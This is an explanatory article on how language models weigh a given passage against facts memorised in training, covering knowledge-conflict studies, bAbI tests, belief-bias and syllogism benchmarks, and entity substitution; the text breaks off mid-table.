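# When language models answer from memory instead of the given text

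## Two sources of an answer, the passage and the model's memory

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Many people paste a document into such a model, such as a contract, a news story or an encyclopedia article, and ask a question about it. The model may answer from that text, or it may answer from what it learned in training without using the text, and the answer looks the same either way.

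Researchers mostly study the difference with short questions that have short answers. One much-used prompt, from *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023), is "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland?" The passage answer is "London", which the prompt states, and the memorised answer is "Warsaw", which agrees with nearly everything about Poland in the model's training text. Yu and colleagues built 62,992 prompts of this form, from 248 countries and their capitals, to find out when models give each answer.

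The passage, or context, is the text in the prompt. Parametric knowledge, usually called "memory" for short, is what the model learned in training and can produce without any passage. The term "parametric" refers to the model's parameters, or weights, which are the adjustable numbers inside the network.

### How facts get into the weights

Pre-training is the first and longest stage of training. A program gives the network a stretch of text with a piece missing, compares the network's prediction with the real text, and adjusts the weights slightly so the real text becomes more probable. It repeats this across an enormous corpus. Many documents in the corpus connect Poland with Warsaw, so training favours weights that make "Warsaw" a probable continuation of "The capital of Poland is". Nobody enters the fact as a record that the model could look up.

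*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) tested how many facts a model can recall from its training. It turned facts into sentences with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___", and counted a fact as known if the model could fill the gap. On one set of question-like sentences, BERT, an early Google model, had the right word among its top ten guesses 57.1% of the time, compared with 63.5% for a system built for the task.

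Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, tested a model on ordinary questions and named the task closed-book question answering because, as in a closed-book exam, no documents can be consulted and the model has only its weights to draw on. They took three question sets that came with supporting documents, removed the documents, and trained Google's T5 model further to answer from the question alone. On the quiz questions of TriviaQA, the score rose from 29.1 for a T5 with 220 million parameters to 50.1 for one with 11 billion. Extra pre-training on sentences with names and dates blanked out raised the larger model's score to 60.5. Roberts and colleagues also noted that the training objective doesn't guarantee that a model learns any particular fact, and that T5 made up realistic-looking answers when it was unsure.

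The link between model size and factual recall has held up. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested 201 models on increasingly obscure questions and found that, among models of known size, accuracy rises roughly in line with the logarithm of the parameter count. Li cites estimates of two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) directly measured 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter, though in models of at most 20 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Even the best model listed in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, Claude Fable 5.1, reaches only 68% accuracy on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall across several fields.

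A closed-book score can understate what a model remembers, because a model can hold a fact and still fail to produce it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether the weights held a fact, they gave the model the original article text up to the point where the answer would appear. By that test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro held 95 to 98% of the facts. But when the same models had to answer plain questions in varied wordings, without writing out any reasoning first, they failed on 25 to 33% of them. Scores also depend on how often a model declines to answer. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) is a benchmark of recall without tools. According to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of its thousand questions when given only the question, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. Epoch AI has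 since added an instruction that discourages declining.

### How a passage enters, and what the network does with it

The model receives the passage in the prompt, along with the question, and its weights stay the same. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component fetches documents from a database or the web, and the system adds them to the prompt before the model answers. In their survey *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024) observe that conflicts between the documents and the model's memory are unavoidable in such systems, because the documents change while the weights stay fixed. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) give a recent example in *Memory vs. Context?*. Argentina's footballers were world champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final, so a model whose training text ends before that match has learned an outdated answer, and a single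 sentence in the prompt can supply the current one.

Some machinery is necessary for what follows. A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its output is a probability for every token in its vocabulary, as a prediction of the next one. Petroni and colleagues write the last step as

p(next token) = softmax(W h + b)

Here h is a vector, a list of numbers that the network computes at the last position in the text. W and b are weights that turn h into one score, or logit, per token. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so that the probabilities add up to one. The ratio between two tokens' probabilities therefore depends only on the difference between their scores. If "London" scores one point above "Warsaw", it is about 2.7 times as probable, and if it scores three points above, it is about 20 times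 as probable. The probability of an answer of several tokens is the product of the probabilities of the successive tokens.

The network (nearly all current language models are of a type called the transformer) builds h layer by layer. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the update for one token at layer l, with small details left out:

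h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l)

The term a(l) comes from the layer's attention heads and f(l) from its feed-forward part. Each layer adds to the vector, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

Attention heads move information between positions. Each head gives a weight to every token up to the current one and copies information from the tokens with high weights. The word "London" affects the answer only through attention. The feed-forward layers work on each position separately, and according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) they contain about two-thirds of a model's parameters. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) proposed that each unit in these layers stores a "key" that responds to some pattern in the input and a "value" that favours the tokens that tend to follow that pattern.

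The passage and the model's memory don't divide neatly between attention and feed-forward layers, because attention also carries some of the memorised answer. Yu and colleagues point to earlier findings that attention heads extract stored facts from the position of the subject, here "Poland". Researchers can study how the two sources compete because the final vector is a sum of contributions. They can take one head's contribution and calculate how far it raises "London" over "Warsaw".

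### Agreement hides the source

A question with a passage can fall into several cases, according to what the passage contains and what the weights hold.

| Case | Passage | Memory | What the answer reveals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement | Warsaw | Warsaw | "Warsaw" reveals nothing about its source |
| Conflict | London | Warsaw | "London" points to the passage, "Warsaw" to memory |
| Passage lacks the answer | Polish rivers only | Warsaw | "Warsaw" points to memory, or to a good guess |
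| Memory lacks the answer | The capital of an invented country | Nothing | The right city points to the passage |

If both lack the answer, the model can only decline or guess.

In the first row, where the passage and the model's memory agree, a correct answer doesn't show whether the model used the passage. A model that ignored the passage and one that used it carefully both answer "Warsaw" and get full marks. Adding more questions of the same kind doesn't help, because each has the same problem. Such agreement is common in practice. SQuAD, one of the best-known reading tests, took its passages from Wikipedia, which is also a staple of pre-training text.

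A conflict between the passage and the model's memory can show which one an answer came from, but only if the model has the fact in memory. Fouilhé and colleagues checked this by asking models to complete each fact without a contradicting sentence in the prompt. GPT-2 and the Pythia models (an openly published family) of up to 2.8 billion parameters recalled none of the book authors in the test. When those models repeated a false author from the prompt, they appeared to be reading faithfully, but they had no conflicting answer in memory. For capitals and official languages, models of 1.4 billion parameters or more recalled at least 85% of the answers, so the prompt did conflict with memory in most of those cases.

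Researchers therefore often start by sorting questions by whether the model already knows the answer. Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2024), in *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems*, count a fact as known if the model answers correctly without the passage, and as unknown if it does not. They apply this test only to questions of general knowledge, because a question such as what a narrator meant by a remark makes no sense without its text.

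In a related approach, *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) compares whole scores with and without the passage and treats the gain as the benefit of reading. This is sensible, but a result from Calderon and colleagues suggests that the gain can include some recall. The models they studied often produced a fact after seeing the text that leads up to it, with the answer itself cut off. A passage can therefore raise a score by helping a model recall the answer.

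### Three kinds of conflict

Xu and colleagues distinguish three kinds of knowledge conflict. The Warsaw and London case is a context-memory conflict, in which the passage and the weights give different answers to the same question. They attribute this kind to either changes in the world since training or false information in the passage. The passage is right in the first case and wrong in the second, so whether a model should follow it depends on the cause.

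Inter-context conflict is a disagreement between documents. A RAG system may fetch one page that gives Warsaw and another that gives London, and the model has to choose between them whether or not it has a memory of its own. Intra-memory conflict is a disagreement within the model's weights. The model gives different answers to two wordings of the same question, often because the training text was inconsistent. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) notes that context-memory conflict differs in practice because an experimenter can partly control it by adding context.

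The kinds of conflict interfere with each other. If a model answers "Warsaw" to one phrasing of a question and "Kraków" to another, it has no single memorised answer for the passage to contradict. Memories also differ between models, so prompts that create a conflict for one model may not do so for another. Xu and colleagues therefore advise choosing test questions to suit the memory of the model being tested.

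### Misreading, guessing and patterns in the dataset

A model can answer a question about a passage wrongly without relying on its memory, and it can also answer correctly without using either the passage or its memory. Three other faults produce similar results.

Misreading is the simplest kind of error. A model given a passage that names the capitals of both Poland and Portugal may answer a question about Poland's capital with "Lisbon". The model used the passage but picked the wrong city from it. This answer matches neither the passage answer nor the memorised one, so careful researchers count it separately.

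Guessing is harder to spot, so even a correct answer given without a passage is weak evidence that the model recalled the fact. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, give the example of a model that correctly completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden". The model may have stored her birthplace, or it may have relied on her Swedish-sounding name. To separate guesses from firmer predictions, they reworded each query and counted a prediction as confident only if it stayed among the model's top three for at least five of the wordings. To find rules of thumb about names, they used invented people, about whom no model can have stored anything. They also re-examined 1,209 facts that earlier work had treated as known to GPT-2 XL because the model completed them correctly. The model had probably relied on such a rule of thumb for 510 of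 these, and 365 were probably too obscure for it to have memorised.

Patterns in the dataset are regularities of the test itself. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, looked for them by scrambling either the questions or the passages. One of their tests, the Children's Book Test, gives twenty sentences of a story and asks for the word missing from the twenty-first. Where that word was a verb, a small network scored 52.5% with the proper story and 55.7% with a scrambled one. The network predates large-scale pre-training, so it probably wasn't using stored world knowledge. The sentence with the gap gave it enough information to reach that score. Dataset patterns are harder to separate from memory in today's models, because patterns learned in training are also stored in the weights. The useful distinction is whether the model has stored the fact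 in question or only how such questions are usually answered.

Some methods try to sort individual answers by source, typically by giving each answer a score that is higher if it seems to come from memory. The usual measure of such a detector is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen answer from memory scores higher than a randomly chosen answer that did not come from memory. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. AUROC measures only how well the detector ranks answers. The share of answers it labels correctly also depends on where its user sets the cut-off and on how common each kind of answer is, so a detector with an AUROC of 0.9 does not necessarily label 90% of answers correctly.

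### Why a reading test should measure reading

People most need a model to read the given text when its memory cannot help, such as with a contract signed last week, a patient's notes, or a report of yesterday's match. A high score that depends partly on recalled Wikipedia facts is a poor guide to how well the model will handle these texts.

A model that recalls facts better than another can be worse at keeping to a given text. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) scored the same models on recall without tools and, separately, on whether their long answers kept to a document in the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 30.7% on recall and 69.9% on keeping to the document, while OpenAI's o3 scored 57.1% and 36.2%. The two tests use different questions and marking, so the gap between one model's two scores means little, but the order of the two models reverses from one test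 to the other. A single score that combined recall and reading would hide this reversal.

The problem also affects research on reading. Kaushik and Lipton argue that if nobody has reported how well a new method does without the passage or without the question, we can't tell from a higher score whether it matches questions to passages better than the method it replaced.

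## bAbI stories and tests that withhold the passage

A model's memory can interfere with a reading test only if the model remembers something relevant. To control for this, researchers can write stories about a made-up world, where nothing from training helps, or remove the passage and count how many questions the model still answers correctly. Both methods are older than today's large models, and pre-training has changed what their results mean.

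### Stories from a simulated world

*Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (Weston, Bordes and colleagues, 2015) introduced bAbI, a set of 20 small reading tasks from Facebook's AI laboratory. A program simulates a few characters who walk between rooms, pick things up, hand them over and put them down, much as in a text adventure game. It turns each event into a short sentence. Because it also tracks where everything is, it can work out the right answer to every question it generates. The vocabulary is about 150 words, and a typical task has four characters, six locations and three objects. Answers are one word or a short list, so they are easy to mark.

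In a sample from task 1, Mary goes to the bathroom, John moves to the hallway, and Mary then travels to the office. The question "Where is Mary?" can be answered from one sentence, but the reader has to notice that it overrides an earlier one. Task 2 questions require two sentences. For example, if John is in the playground and has picked up the football, then the football is in the playground. Task 3 questions, such as where the apple was before it was in the kitchen, require three.

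Many training documents mention a Mary, but none of them shows which of six rooms Mary is in at the end of a bAbI story that a program has just generated. A model that answers incorrectly has misread the story or guessed.

Such errors can be common. *In-context Interference in Chat-based Large Language Models* (Coleman, Hurtado and Lomonaco, 2023) uses bAbI because only the story can supply the answer. Vicuna 13B, an open chat model, answered 58% of the questions correctly on full stories. Coleman and colleagues then cut each story to its last two sentences, kept 50 that the model could answer, and put more and more of them into one session. By the eighth story, accuracy had fallen from 100% to about 75%. A context-faithfulness test that counted every departure from the passage as recall would misclassify all of these errors.

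Weston and colleagues considered outside knowledge from the start, so they released the bAbI tasks in ordinary English, in Hindi, and in shuffled English words that people cannot read. A method that learns only from the training stories should do about equally well on all three versions, but they expected a method with outside resources to do better on some than on others.

Models trained on bAbI have since solved the original tasks. Tamari, Richardson and colleagues (2022), in *Dyna-bAbI*, report accuracy above 99% for both networks designed for bAbI and general pre-trained models. They then rebuilt the generator so that it could combine skills that the original tasks keep apart, such as tracking an object while working out who "he" is. On the new combinations, accuracy dropped by 20 to 50% for the pre-trained models and by 50 to 80% for the networks designed for bAbI, so the near-perfect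 scores had depended partly on the fixed form of the tasks. Pre-training helped a good deal even though remembered facts are useless in these stories. This suggests that pre-training also improves a model's reading, and that a pre-trained model's lead on a reading test doesn't come entirely from memory.

### A sheep that is afraid of mice

Memory could help a model more in tasks 15 and 16. Task 15 tests deduction. In the sample that Weston and colleagues print, sheep are afraid of wolves, Gertrude is a sheep, and the question is what Gertrude is afraid of. This story agrees with common belief, but the program also generates stories that don't. *Selection-Inference* (Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins, 2022) includes one in which wolves and sheep are both afraid of mice, mice are afraid of cats, and cats are afraid of wolves. The story has one named animal of each kind, and the possible answers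 are sheep, cat, mouse and wolf.

| Animal in the question | Passage answer | What common belief suggests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Winona, a sheep | Mice | Wolves |
| Gertrude, a wolf | Mice | None of the four |
| Jessica, a mouse | Cats | Cats |
| Emily, a cat | Wolves | Dogs, which are not an option |

To answer the question about Winona, a model has to find the sentences that identify her as a sheep and describe what sheep fear, then combine them. A model that uses the story only to learn that she is a sheep, and relies on memory for what sheep fear, will answer "wolves". The same shortcut gives the right answer about Jessica, so a score for the whole story mixes questions where memory conflicts with the story and questions where they agree.

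Even the answer "wolves" for Winona doesn't prove recall, because the story also says that cats are afraid of wolves, and a model could have used that line by mistake. Distinguishing the two explanations would require asking many such questions and checking whether "wolves" appears as the answer for sheep more often than other wrong animals that the story makes equally available. A no-context probe with the original question wouldn't help, because "What is Winona afraid of?" means nothing without the story, and any association the model has between sheep and wolves becomes relevant only once the story identifies Winona as a sheep. The probe would have to ask what sheep are afraid of.

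Task 16 tests induction. For example, if Lily is a white swan and Greg is also a swan, then Greg is probably white. The animals are swans, lions, frogs and rhinos, and the possible colours are white, yellow, green and gray, so each animal's natural colour is among the options. In one story a lion called Brian is white, so the best answer for another lion is "white", but a model relying on memory might answer "yellow". However, these stories give weaker evidence for the answer than those in task 15. Another story has two white rhinos and a green one, and the question is the colour of a fourth. Creswell and colleagues accept that both white and green are possible conclusions. An error on task 16 is therefore a weaker sign than an error on task 15 that the model answered from memory instead of the passage.

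### Selection-Inference and the larger model that did worse

Creswell and colleagues wanted a model to reason from the story alone. Their method, Selection-Inference, uses the same language model in two roles and limits the model's input at each step.

In the selection step, the model receives the story and the question. A program computes the probability the model assigns to each sentence of the story as the next piece of text, takes the most probable one, and repeats this until it has enough sentences. Creswell and colleagues restricted the selection to sentences from the story because the model often made up facts when it could write its selection freely. For Winona, the program selects the sentences stating that she is a sheep and that sheep are afraid of mice. In the inference step, the model receives only those two sentences, without the question or the rest of the story, and writes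 the conclusion that Winona is afraid of mice. The program adds this new sentence to the story and, on harder problems, repeats both steps with the longer story.

Memory could still affect either step. The model might assign a higher probability to a familiar sentence than to the relevant one, or it might infer "wolves" from two sentences about mice. Neither happened on task 15, where the method, given five worked examples in the prompt, was the only one in the comparison to answer every question correctly.

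The full comparison covered ten tasks, five from bAbI (tasks 1, 2, 3, 15 and 16) and five from ProofWriter. ProofWriter is a collection of logic puzzles in which the model has to judge a statement true or false from arbitrary facts and rules, such as a rule that all quiet things are cold. The models were two from DeepMind's Gopher family, with 7 billion and 280 billion parameters. In the table, "chain of thought" means that the worked examples included written reasoning.

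| Method | 7B model | 280B model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free answer | 2.94% | 31.19% |
| Free answer with chain of thought | 41.32% | 44.03% |
| Free answer with Selection-Inference | 58.75% | not tested |
| Multiple choice | 57.31% | 51.45% |

A free answer counted as correct only if its first sentence matched the right answer exactly. For multiple choice, the listed option to which the model gave the highest probability counted as its answer. Guessing among the options would score about 35% if all ten tasks count equally, since tasks 1 to 3 had six options, tasks 15 and 16 had four, and ProofWriter had two.

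On multiple choice, the smaller model beat one 40 times its size. Creswell and colleagues call this surprising and suggest in a footnote that the larger model could have stronger priors, meaning firmer expectations from training, and might favour the idea that sheep are afraid of wolves over a story that says otherwise. They say this needs further investigation. Only tasks 15 and 16 clearly include answers that prior knowledge could favour. If those two tasks alone produced the 5.9-point gap, the larger model must have scored about 29 points lower on them. Small changes to the prompt can also move average scores by 5.9 points or more. When Creswell and colleagues listed the options in the prompt, average multiple-choice accuracy on bAbI fell from 44.9% to 37.9%.

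On the ProofWriter puzzles, the 7B model scored 0.34% in the free-answer setting, although a model that always answered "true" would be right about half the time. Poor reasoning cannot explain a score so far below chance, so the model must nearly always have written something that didn't match the expected form. Much of the jump from 2.94% to 58.75% may therefore come from better-formatted answers. Selection-Inference scored only 1.4 points higher than the same model did on multiple choice, though the free-answer setting is harder.

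### Questions without passages, and passages without questions

Kaushik and Lipton's scrambling tests, which showed that a network could fill gaps in children's stories without the right story, also covered bAbI. For the question-only version, they randomised the passages. For the passage-only version, they kept each passage with its answer and assigned the questions at random. They then trained a small network on each version, so it could learn whatever still predicted the answer.

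| bAbI task | Undamaged | Question only | Passage only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, one supporting fact | 100% | 18% | 53% |
| 2, two supporting facts | 100% | 17% | 86% |
| 3, three supporting facts | 39% | 22% | 60% |
| 15, deduction | 100% | 34% | 64% |
| 16, induction | 48% | 26% | 47% |
| 18, relative size | 93% | 91% | 53% |

The question-only scores on tasks 1 to 3 are close to the 17% expected from guessing among six rooms, as they should be if the question contains no clue to the answer. The passage-only scores are more troubling, because on task 2 the network found the right room 86% of the time even though its input didn't specify which object the question was about. Regularities in how the program writes its stories must make some rooms much more likely than others to be the answer. Kaushik and Lipton found passage-only accuracy above 50% on 14 of the 20 tasks.

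Task 18 has the opposite weakness. Without a usable story, the network still got 91% of its questions right, such as whether a cupboard will fit in a box. The objects' sizes probably change little between stories, so the network could learn them during training. A pre-trained model would not need to learn them from bAbI, because it has already learned that cupboards are bigger than boxes.

Withholding the passage therefore tests different things in a model trained only on bAbI and in a pre-trained model. Kaushik and Lipton's network had no knowledge of the world beyond bAbI's examples, so when it succeeded without the passage, it had found a pattern in the dataset. A no-context probe gives a pre-trained model the question without training it on the damaged data, so a correct answer may come from the model's knowledge of the world. *Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension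 Tests* (2023), which deals with language examinations, uses the term "zero comprehension" for questions that a candidate can answer from world knowledge without the passage. Dataset patterns can still help a pre-trained model, particularly if the prompt contains worked examples or the answer options give a hint.

Creswell and colleagues checked for hints of this second kind by showing their models only the answer options, without the story or question. Averaged over all models and multiple-choice tasks, accuracy differed from chance by 0.08 percentage points, and they concluded that the datasets weren't biased. But the spread around that average was 8.74 points, so accuracy could have been above chance on some tasks and below it on others.

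Another test compared scores with and without the passage on 2WikiMultiHop, a set of questions that each combine two facts from Wikipedia, such as when Michael Baden-Powell's father died. With the question alone, the models scored 13.6% on average. When the prompt also contained Wikipedia paragraphs, some relevant and some not, the score fell to 1.5%. With only the relevant facts, in a compact list, it rose to 35.6%. If reading is measured as the score with the passage minus the score without it, the result is negative for the paragraphs and 22 points for the list, although both contained the facts the models needed. Answers again had to match exactly, so the long paragraphs may have lowered the score by changing the form of the answers as well as by hiding the facts.

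### Giving the model the wrong passage

Leaving the passage out also makes the prompt unlike any that a fine-tuned system was trained on. In *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, Creswell and Shanahan (2022) kept the form of the prompt but replaced the passage with one from a different question. They reasoned that a system that works from the passage should fail when the passage is irrelevant, while one that relies on its weights should still answer correctly.

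The questions covered school science, and each came with a list of facts sufficient to answer it. In one, a student in Maine sees many small pieces of rock on a mountain trail, and the task is to choose what probably made them: sand blowing into cracks, leaves pressing down, ice breaking large rocks apart, or shells and bones sticking together. Anyone who remembers a little geology can pick the ice without reading the facts, since memory and the passage lead to the same answer on questions like this.

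Creswell and Shanahan's system extends Selection-Inference with a "halter", another model that checks after each step whether the latest conclusion is enough to answer the question. If no conclusion is enough within a set number of steps, the system returns "Unknown". When the halter chooses among the answer options, it is given the last conclusion but not the question. Of the two baselines, one writes a proof and then an answer in a single pass, with access to the question. The other adds an answering step to EntailmentWriter, an existing system for building proofs. All three systems used models with 7 billion parameters.

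| System | Right passage | Random passage | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selection-Inference with halter | 72.4% | 9.4% | 63.0 |
| Proof, then answer | 64.6% | 30.0% | 34.6 |
| EntailmentWriter, then answer | 50.0% | 23.0% | 27.0 |

Creswell and Shanahan say that "cheating" or chance could account for almost half of the baselines' accuracy. The questions they print have four options each, so blind guessing would score about 25%. One baseline scored five points above that and the other scored two points below, so neither result is much evidence that the systems answered from memory. Their own system scored well below 25% because it could decline to answer, while a system that must always choose an option could hardly score 9.4% unless it was misled.

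The test may also underestimate memory, because a passage about airport runways can distract a model from a question about rocks that it would have answered correctly with no passage. The differences do show how much each system gained from the right passage, and Selection-Inference with the halter gained by far the most.

For ProofWriter, Creswell and Shanahan removed part of the passage instead. They kept the rules needed for each puzzle and left out the facts, so no valid proof was possible. Their system then scored 29.5%, and the two baselines scored 61.2% and 53.4%. Each answer is true or false, so chance is 50%. The EntailmentWriter baseline had barely learned the task, scoring only 53.5% with the complete passage, so its failure to get worse without the facts is not evidence for or against its answering from memory.

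The other baseline's 61.2% is above chance, but probably not because of memory, since no training document establishes whether an invented squirrel is kind. A system can guess the answer from the rules alone. If the last rule in the proof ends with "then it is not kind", the system can guess that "The squirrel is kind" is false without knowing anything about the squirrel. Creswell and Shanahan suggest this kind of shortcut.

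Their own system's result supports the same conclusion. It answered "Unknown" in 69.7% of cases, which was the correct response and accounts for its low score. If that percentage and the score refer to the same set of puzzles, it gave an answer to the other 30.3% and was right on nearly all of those. Without any facts, it could hardly have done that unless the rules revealed the answers. The ProofWriter test is therefore good evidence about shortcuts in the puzzles, but not about what the models remembered.

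### Passages that contradict common belief

Removing the passage or replacing it with a random one tests whether a model still gives the same answers when it shouldn't. A passage that contradicts common beliefs gives a more direct test. Later researchers created such passages by substituting facts in real ones. In *Locke's Holiday*, Søgaard (2021) wrote very short passages from scratch. One is "Washington is a number. Boston is a city." When asked "What is Washington?", both systems he tested on it answered "a city".

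Psychologists call this kind of error belief bias, the tendency to judge a statement by prior beliefs instead of its logical support. Søgaard wrote 20 such examples, and three people answered all of them correctly. He then generated 11,699 more by putting random nouns into the same sentence patterns, and named the collection Auto-Locke. One of its passages is "Ranch is a lobe. Vineyard is an inn."

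All four systems Søgaard tested did far worse on Auto-Locke than on the Wikipedia passages of SQuAD 2.0. Exact matches fell from 86.5% to 26.7% for TransformerQA, which uses a pre-trained transformer, and from 59.3% to 30.4% for ELMo-BiDAF, an older design. Søgaard suggests that systems with stronger language models may be more prone to belief bias. The scores are only weak evidence for this, because TransformerQA still beat ELMo-BiDAF on Auto-Locke by 39.0 to 34.6 on F1, which gives credit for partly correct answers.

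Another explanation is that the passages contain tempting wrong answers. These systems could only copy a phrase from the passage, and the sentence about Boston gave them "a city" to copy. Søgaard tested this explanation by filling all the slots with unrelated random nouns. On the simplest pattern, NAQANet's accuracy rose from 15% to 21%. He concluded that tempting words explain only a small part of the error and that the clash with common belief explains most of it.

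That conclusion is stronger than the control supports. One of the passages with random nouns is "Bondsman is a winning post. Megillah is a giantism." Asked what a bondsman is, NAQANet answered "Megillah". No common belief connects a bondsman with a megillah, so this can't be a memorised answer. Sentences this odd are unlike anything in the system's training data, and it may have failed to parse them. In the Washington example, the passage does conflict with memory, but many of the generated examples probably test how systems handle strange text.

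### Content effects in logic

Logic puzzles are another way to separate memory from the given text. The premises serve as the passage, and the model must judge whether a conclusion follows from them, regardless of whether it is true. Memory can help the model determine only whether the conclusion is true. A model shows a content effect if its judgment depends on what the argument is about.

*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) compared people with several models on new versions of three classic tasks. The simplest is close to a one-sentence reading test. The prompt begins "If puddles are bigger than seas, then" and the model has to choose between "seas are bigger than puddles" and "seas are smaller than puddles". The second follows from the premise, although the first is true in reality. People and models both did well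 on this task, with no statistically significant effect of content on accuracy. One model, Chinchilla, was strongly biased without examples but scored almost perfectly after seeing a few.

Syllogisms were harder. A syllogism has two premises and a conclusion, and it is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. Suppose that all students read and that some people who read are professors. It does not follow that some students are professors, because the professors who read may not be students. Readers tend to see this, but they are much more likely to accept the same argument with "write essays" in place of "are professors", since students do write essays. Lampinen and colleagues found that people and every model they tested, including GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, were more accurate when belief and logic supported the same answer, mainly because they accepted believable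 conclusions whether or not the argument was valid. Larger models were generally more accurate, but they were not always less affected by believability.

Familiar content helps in their third task, the Wason selection task. Four cards each have a condition on one side and a result on the other, and the participant chooses which cards to turn over to check a rule. If the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, and the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16, the right choice is beer and 16. People find this much easier than a rule about letters and numbers with the same structure. Chinchilla, GPT-3.5 and the larger PaLM 2 also did significantly better with realistic rules. A model tested on familiar rules can therefore look better at applying a passage's rules than it would be with unfamiliar ones.

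A content effect differs slightly from a context-memory conflict. When a model answers "wolves" about Winona, it replaces one fact with another. When it accepts an invalid argument because the conclusion is true, it may have read the premises correctly but judged whether the conclusion is true instead of whether it follows. Researchers who use syllogisms to measure context faithfulness can't easily tell these errors apart.

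### Results from 2025 and 2026

The best recent models show much smaller content effects on ordinary syllogisms. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms. One valid argument runs from "All mammals walk" and "Whales are mammals" to the conclusion that whales walk. They measured belief bias as

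bias = accuracy where belief and logic agree − accuracy where they conflict

The average was 10.8 percentage points. The top models were below 2 points, and the worst reached 46.9. Models that reasoned better overall tended to show less bias, with a correlation of −0.565.

The measure is flawed because its formula puts every item in one of two groups, but half of the syllogisms use invented words such as "blargs" and "zimons", so their conclusions are neither believable nor unbelievable. Poddar and colleagues counted these conclusions as not believable, which put valid arguments about blargs in the conflict group. A model that tends to reject arguments with invented words would then appear to have belief bias. The low figures for the top models are still encouraging, because a model that often followed belief against logic would do clearly worse on the conflict group.

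A shared task in 2026, SemEval-2026 Task 11, gave research teams a cleaner test. According to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), one of the entries, it had 960 syllogisms balanced across the four combinations of valid or invalid and believable or unbelievable. The organisers penalised content effects heavily. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) gives the formula for the combined score:

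score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + CE))

The content effect (CE) is the average of two accuracy gaps, one between valid and invalid arguments and one between plausible and implausible arguments, each balanced for the other. If accuracy and CE are both in percentage points, a system with 95% accuracy scores 95 with no content effect, about 56 with an effect of one point, and about 34 with an effect of five. A team could therefore gain more by eliminating a small remaining content effect than by answering a few more syllogisms correctly.

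One way to remove them is to replace the words with symbols that carry no meaning. *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reports that writing the problems in formal notation can reduce the bias. In *An AI Monkey Gets Grapes for Sure* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 judged all 256 forms of the classic syllogism. It got 255 right (99.6%) when the terms were words and all 256 right when they were long strings of random symbols. A difference of one answer is too small to show that the words misled it. Its explanations were less reliable than its verdicts. With words, 16 of the correct verdicts came with a wrong explanation, and with random symbols roughly 10% did. The smaller GPT-5-nano got 97.7% of the verdicts right with words. Both models date from 2025, and OpenAI has released stronger ones since.

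Having the model write out its reasoning is a less dependable remedy. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models which reason step by step often keep the bias of their direct answers. In one example, the premises did not establish whether birds are cows. The model still called the argument for "No birds are cows" a classic example of valid deduction, apparently because the conclusion is true. Written reasoning can thus make an answer from memory appear to follow from the premises.

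Some recent models also have trouble when new text counts against an answer. In *DERELAB* (2026), a model judges whether a conclusion holds and then receives further information that strengthens or weakens the case. On one type of problem, GPT-5.1 correctly changed "yes" to "no" after weakening information only 3.5% of the time. Its accuracy was 93.5 points lower when the new information went against its first answer than when it fit. For Gemma-4-12B, a much smaller open model, the gap was 8.2 points, so the problem doesn't simply shrink as models get larger. On a second type of problem, with simpler updates, GPT-5.1's gap was about 25 points. However, GPT-5.1 had based the answer it failed to revise on earlier text in the prompt, and a model can keep such an answer even when its training favours neither side.

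## Changing a fact in the passage

Invented stories and syllogisms limit how much a model can rely on memory, but people rarely give chatbots texts like these. To test reading on ordinary documents, a researcher can take a real passage, change the fact that answers the question, and see whether the model's answer changes too.

### Entity substitution step by step

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) wrote a program that makes such changes automatically, described in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. In their first example, the question is who the United States fought in the First World War. In the original passage, the United States declares war on Germany on April 6, 1917. The program changes "Germany" to "Taiwan", and the model still answers "Germany".

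The program first uses spaCy, a free language-processing tool, to select only questions whose answer is a person, date, number, organisation or location. It then replaces every mention of the answer in the passage with a substitute, which becomes the new correct answer. The question stays the same. The model answers each question twice, once with the original passage and once with the altered one. Longpre and colleagues kept only the questions that the model had answered correctly from the original. They sorted its replies to the altered passages into the old answer, the new answer and "other".

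They used four kinds of substitution. Their examples below come from a passage in which Saint Peter guards the gates of heaven.

| Substitution | Rule for choosing the new answer | Example | Fluent | Answer found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
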